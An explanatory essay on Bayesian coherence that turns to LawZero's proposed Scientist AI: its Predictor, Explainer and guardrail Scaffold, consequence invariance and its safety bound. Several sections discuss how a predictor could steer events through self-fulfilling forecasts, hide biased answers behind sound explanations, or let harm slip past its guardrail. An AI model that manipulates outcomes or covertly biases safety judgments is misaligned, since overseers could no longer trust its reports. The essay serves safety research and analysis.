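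Later authors have tried to improve on Garber's solution by allowing the theory to explain the evidence without entailing it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are unsound or poorly motivated. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style* argues that the whole approach fails and that classical Bayesianism already had a solution. The dispute is mostly about how credences should change over time, since Einstein's credences could have been coherent both before and after his calculation.

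### Does agreement show that claims are true?

Philosophers also use "coherence" to mean that claims support one another, as the parts of a convincing story do. To avoid confusion, we can say that such claims hang together. One way to measure this is to compare the probability that two claims are both true with what it would be if they were unrelated. In the Leeds example, rain and a late train hang together because their joint probability is 0.20, whereas it would be 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.128 if they were unrelated. A forecaster can still give incoherent probabilities to claims that hang together. Probabilities of 0.4 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather are coherent, even though the two claims can't both be true.

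Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence. Suppose one of ten equally likely genes causes a disease, and two laboratories investigate separately. Each has a 0.5 chance of finding the right gene, and otherwise names one of the ten at random. A laboratory therefore names the right gene with probability 0.55 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.05. When the first laboratory names a gene, that gene's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.55. When the second names the same gene, it rises to 0.93, because two laboratories would rarely name the same wrong gene.

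The result depends on the laboratories being independent and doing better than guessing. If the second laboratory copied the first, the probability would stay at 0.55. If both always guessed, their agreement would leave it at 0.10. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, credits Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann with proofs that, under certain conditions, agreement can't support a claim when none of the reports supports it individually. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds an exception when witnesses also agree on incidental details. This is plausible, since two people who each made up a story would be unlikely to invent the same red umbrella.

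Bovens and Hartmann argue in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no general ranking of sets of claims by coherence can ensure that, other things being equal, a more coherent set is more likely to be true. An invented example shows how such a ranking can fail. Each set below contains three claims, each reported by a separate source. A weak source is twice as likely to make its report if the claim is true as if it is false, and a strong source is ten times as likely. The first four columns give the probabilities before the reports, and the last two give the probability after the reports that all three claims are true.

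| Set | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, after weak reports | All true, after strong reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Both sets start with the same chance of being wholly true and have equally reliable sources. The first set ends up more probable if the sources are weak, but the second does if they are strong. Reports from strong sources nearly rule out two or three sources being wrong, so the main remaining risk is a single false claim, which only the first set allows. How well the claims fit together is supposed to depend on the claims, not on who reports them. So whichever set a measure of this fit ranks higher, its ranking will be wrong for either weak or strong sources.

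Olsson reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof. According to a review of his book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he finds that high coherence, in this second sense, can't ensure a high probability of truth, and that greater coherence doesn't generally make truth more likely.

These results leave some room for disagreement about what "other things being equal" means. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that the conditions Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed are not clearly the right ones, and that other plausible choices avoid their result. Bovens and Hartmann keep part of the idea in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, where they construct a ranking that leaves some pairs of sets unranked. None of this affects the case of the two laboratories, where the value of agreement depends on how reliable and independent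 the sources are.

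## Can an AI be built around consistent probabilities?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would learn to give probabilities that agree with one another and with the evidence. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Bengio and colleagues argue that today's chatbots can end up with goals nobody chose, partly because they are trained on human ratings and partly because they learn to imitate people, who write to further their own goals.

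The main part of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that reads a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. It does not hold conversations or take actions. LawZero has published the design and a mathematical argument for its safety, but has not yet demonstrated a working version.

### Recording who said what

Suppose the maker of a herbal supplement writes on its website that the supplement improves sleep. A language model trained on this page learns to produce that claim, and the more copies its training data contains, the more likely the model is to repeat it. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a record such as "The maker's website stated in 2025 that the supplement improves sleep", which is true whether or not the supplement works.

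This step is called contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven statements go into the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as a "communication act", with its source and date. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference but can still be included as something a person said.

Whether the supplement improves sleep is then a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer because the design requires any explanation of why someone made a claim to consider whether the claim is true. Suppose the Predictor starts with a probability of 0.30 that the supplement works. The maker wants sales, so it would publish the claim on its website with probability 0.95 if the supplement works and 0.90 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the published claim raises the Predictor's probability only to 0.31.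 An independent laboratory would report a benefit with probability 0.8 if the supplement works and 0.1 if it doesn't, so a favourable report raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.78. If a thousand shops then copy the maker's text, and would have copied it whether or not the supplement works, the probability stays at 0.78.

A user can ask the Predictor either whether the supplement improves sleep or whether a doctor would say that it does. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that the first question should reveal what the system itself has inferred, while the second gets the kind of answer a language model gives.

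### Training toward the posterior

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior given all the records:

Pₙ(y given x) = P₀(y given x and Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is the prior. The prior covers "causal models", which are programs that describe what causes what, and it might give shorter programs more probability. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero if all the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. This is stricter than requiring consistency, so J would penalise the coherent but dogmatic forecast for Leeds.

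Nobody can calculate the posterior for every statement a language can express, so training can't compare each answer with the correct one. Bengio and colleagues instead describe a process that works by removing inconsistencies, which requires comparing many related answers. A second program, the Explainer, supplies the statements for these comparisons.

For the supplement, the Explainer might propose "The maker paid for the laboratory's study". The Predictor might then give this statement a probability of 0.4. If the maker paid, the laboratory would have reported a benefit anyway, so the probability that the supplement works is still 0.31. If the maker didn't pay, it is 0.78. The averaged answer is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.59, which conflicts with a direct answer of 0.78. The objective penalises this conflict, and training can remove it by lowering the direct answer or by changing the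 other three probabilities. Only the rest of the evidence can show which change is right.

The finished system could either answer directly or average over several sets of statements from the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare direct answers to quick intuition and averaged ones to careful reasoning, and expect averaging to help. In Potash's test of ordinary language models, neither kind of answer was reliably closer to the truth, so any advantage would have to come from the new training.

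The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), it may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor, a neutral estimator, checks them. But the Predictor can check only the statements it receives. If the Explainer never mentions who paid for the study, the direct answer of 0.78 may go unchallenged.

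### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Consistency is harder to define when people react to a forecast. For example, a town might ask an AI system how likely its pharmacies are to run out of a medicine this week. If the system publishes a probability q, some residents stock up, and the chance of a shortage becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. Publishing 0.2 would therefore raise the chance to 0.3 and make the forecast wrong.

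Bengio and colleagues therefore require that the released number still be the Predictor's answer once its release is taken into account:

q = Q(y given x and do(release q))

Q is the Predictor's probability, and "do" means that we imagine setting the released number ourselves and ask what would follow. A forecast of a shortage would normally be evidence that stocks were already low, but a number we set ourselves is not evidence of this. In the example, q = 0.2 + 0.5q, so q is 0.4. If the system releases 0.4, the chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, as forecast.

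At least one solution exists if the chance of a shortage changes smoothly with the published number. If the chance jumps, there may be several solutions or none. Suppose residents panic when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, which makes the chance of a shortage 0.9, and otherwise stay calm, which makes it 0.1. A forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would then be correct once published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, even though the choice largely determines whether the town runs out.

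Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. A rule that favoured the less harmful outcome would select 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the least definite forecast. That rule wouldn't settle this case, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally definite.

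Now suppose that a forecast of 0.5 or higher leads to extra deliveries, which cut the chance of a shortage from 0.7 to 0.1. No forecast is then correct once published. The Scaffold can still release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition. In whole percentages this is 0.49, which is 0.21 too low. But publishing 0.50 would lead to the deliveries and probably prevent the shortage, so the forecast closest to being consistent is not the most useful one.

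All of this assumes that the Predictor can predict what would happen after each number it might release. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these predictions accurately is an open problem. The Predictor releases only one number, so nobody can observe what would have happened if it had released a different one.

### No reward for the effects of an answer

A forecaster who can influence events can be right without understanding them. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. To avoid giving a Predictor an incentive to act this way, the design forbids rewarding, penalising or selecting it in training because of what its answers cause. This rule is called consequence invariance.

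In practice, training uses a fixed set of past records. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but training scores it only on how well those forecasts match the posterior. If LawZero later observes the effects of real answers, it may add them as ordinary records to the data for a new training run. The rule also bars developers from trying out several versions on the public and keeping the one with the happiest users, because that would again reward answers for their effects.

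This restriction is the proposal's main protection against manipulation. Training that rewarded sales would favour a model like the broker's adviser, which gave Clara and David conflicting probabilities and persuaded both to buy shares. The Predictor's training would ignore sales and customer satisfaction, and would penalise such conflicting probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues also ask whether a Predictor could steer the world while staying accurate. They imagine an object that moves one step left or right at a time, where publishing any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for "right" makes that the actual chance. A Predictor could use such forecasts to push the object toward a chosen spot. They define a Predictor without a stake as one that treats equivalent futures alike, so any pull toward the spot five steps right of the centre must come with an equal pull toward the spot five steps left.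 Such a Predictor can't steer the object to the right-hand spot from every position, but they acknowledge that it could still steer toward the centre, which is its own mirror image.

Consequence invariance applies strictly to the training process. An individual Predictor may still violate it through lopsided errors, so showing that the Predictor is safe also requires an argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one by accident.

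### Why coordinated deception should be rare

Bengio explains the idea with the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a player needs 100 such moves, choosing at random succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Steering people toward a disaster against their will should also take many well-chosen answers, so few possible Predictors would do it by chance.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply this to a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies for harm. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 important replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of comparable Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰,⁰⁰⁰.

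Real errors often have a common cause. If one Predictor in a thousand treated a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as harmless, that flaw alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of Predictors making them all would then be one in a thousand. The authors say their figure is illustrative and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that the argument weakens if the training score barely detects harmful patterns of error.

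The argument also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones. Two wrong numbers were enough to mislead Clara and David. The penalty for inconsistency and the lack of any reward for selling shares, rather than the rarity of coordinated deception, would protect them.

### The safety bound

The theorem is about a Predictor with a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold gets the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is with and without the release. The Scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing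 the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it in this way would raise the log-odds of the harm above an acceptable limit, compared with never answering anything. The exact posterior is the judge of how much the harm would increase. The theorem states that at every stage of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is defined by sorting all possible Predictors into groups with similar scores on the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of each group is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all groups.

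If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in every group, and training multiplied that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is no protection. The wider safety argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks with the same score, so R is small.
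2. Training doesn't favour the dangerous ones much, so C is small.
3. The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This isn't automatic, because many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot.
4. Nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer events.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument is no stronger than these assumptions. No one can currently calculate R or C directly. The paper argues that C should be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm, but it doesn't prove that either number is small for any specific danger. It suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

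The first assumption seems the hardest to defend. Nearly all random networks predict badly, so a useful Predictor is unlike almost all of them. Its answers about many topics already fit together, which makes coordination less surprising than in a random network. However, a Predictor with a very good score can make fewer errors. The design also requires training to give enough weight to questions about harm, so errors on those questions should worsen the score.

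A weaker result does not depend on the second assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, which is safe if the third assumption holds. But this does not establish whether a Predictor is safe before it reaches the posterior.

### Imperfect answers and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", so they propose leaving a margin for error. If an action is acceptable when the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05, and the Predictor is at most 0.02 away from the posterior, the system should allow the action only when the Predictor's answer is below 0.03. This works if someone knows the size of the error. They also prove that the Predictor becomes less and less likely to give a confident answer when the posterior is not confident, but the proof assumes that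 its answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask.

A network might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The Scientist AI has to express its reasons as statements in ordinary language, which people can inspect and the Predictor can check. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers would be trustworthy, although it might still fail to report something it knows. A guardrail could then block any action unless the system was confident that the action was safe.

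This doesn't cover knowledge that can't be put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden process could generally give sound explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the argument that such coordination is rare.

The meaning of the statements could change too. When asked which part of the plan might prove hard, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that a latent variable's meaning would drift. For example, "harm" might come to mean harm that someone reports. The guardrail would then miss unreported harm even if all the probabilities were consistent. He expects that the many contexts in which words are used will prevent this, and he proposes tests to check.

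### Misleading evidence

Even the exact posterior can be wrong. If every sleep laboratory used the same faulty monitor, its readings would be recorded as facts, and the posterior could assign a high probability to the claim that a useless supplement works. The safety bound would not detect this danger because it is based on the posterior's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking data quality and reporting more uncertainty when records look suspicious. They don't address deliberate attempts to select misleading data.

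The Predictor also can't run experiments. If two theories fit all the records equally well, it averages their predictions, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain. Being unable to experiment removes one reason to interfere with the world, but it means the Predictor relies on people or other systems to run the experiments that distinguish causes from coincidences.

### Will it work, and in time?

In a podcast interview recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin told Bengio that critics think the method would be less technically solid in practice than on paper. They also think the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Wiblin himself doubted that it could be more capable than current models, as Bengio had suggested, since AI companies would then have good reason to invest in it.

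Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. He conceded that success isn't guaranteed, but argued that even a 1% chance of human extinction makes the attempt worthwhile. That is a good reason to fund the research, but the doubt about timing remains, and a system at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars.

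LawZero plans to use the Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, which could be useful before it matches those agents in general ability. But it would still have to recognise harmful plans by systems that might be more capable. Bengio also told Wiblin that he was working on turning the Predictor into an agent, by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely. The published bound doesn't cover such agents, or people who misuse the Predictor or remove the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "not an absolute guarantee".

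### What exists so far

The paper contains no experiments. It specifies what contextualization and the training objective must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm for either. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The experimental paper that LawZero listed on its research page in November tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, which is a separate question.

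Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor from scratch. They suggest that adapting an existing language model to the new data and objective could provide earlier evidence of whether doing so makes the model safer and its reasoning more accurate.

LawZero now has more resources for such work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and testing the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. In *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, Soltys (2026) reports that LawZero will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
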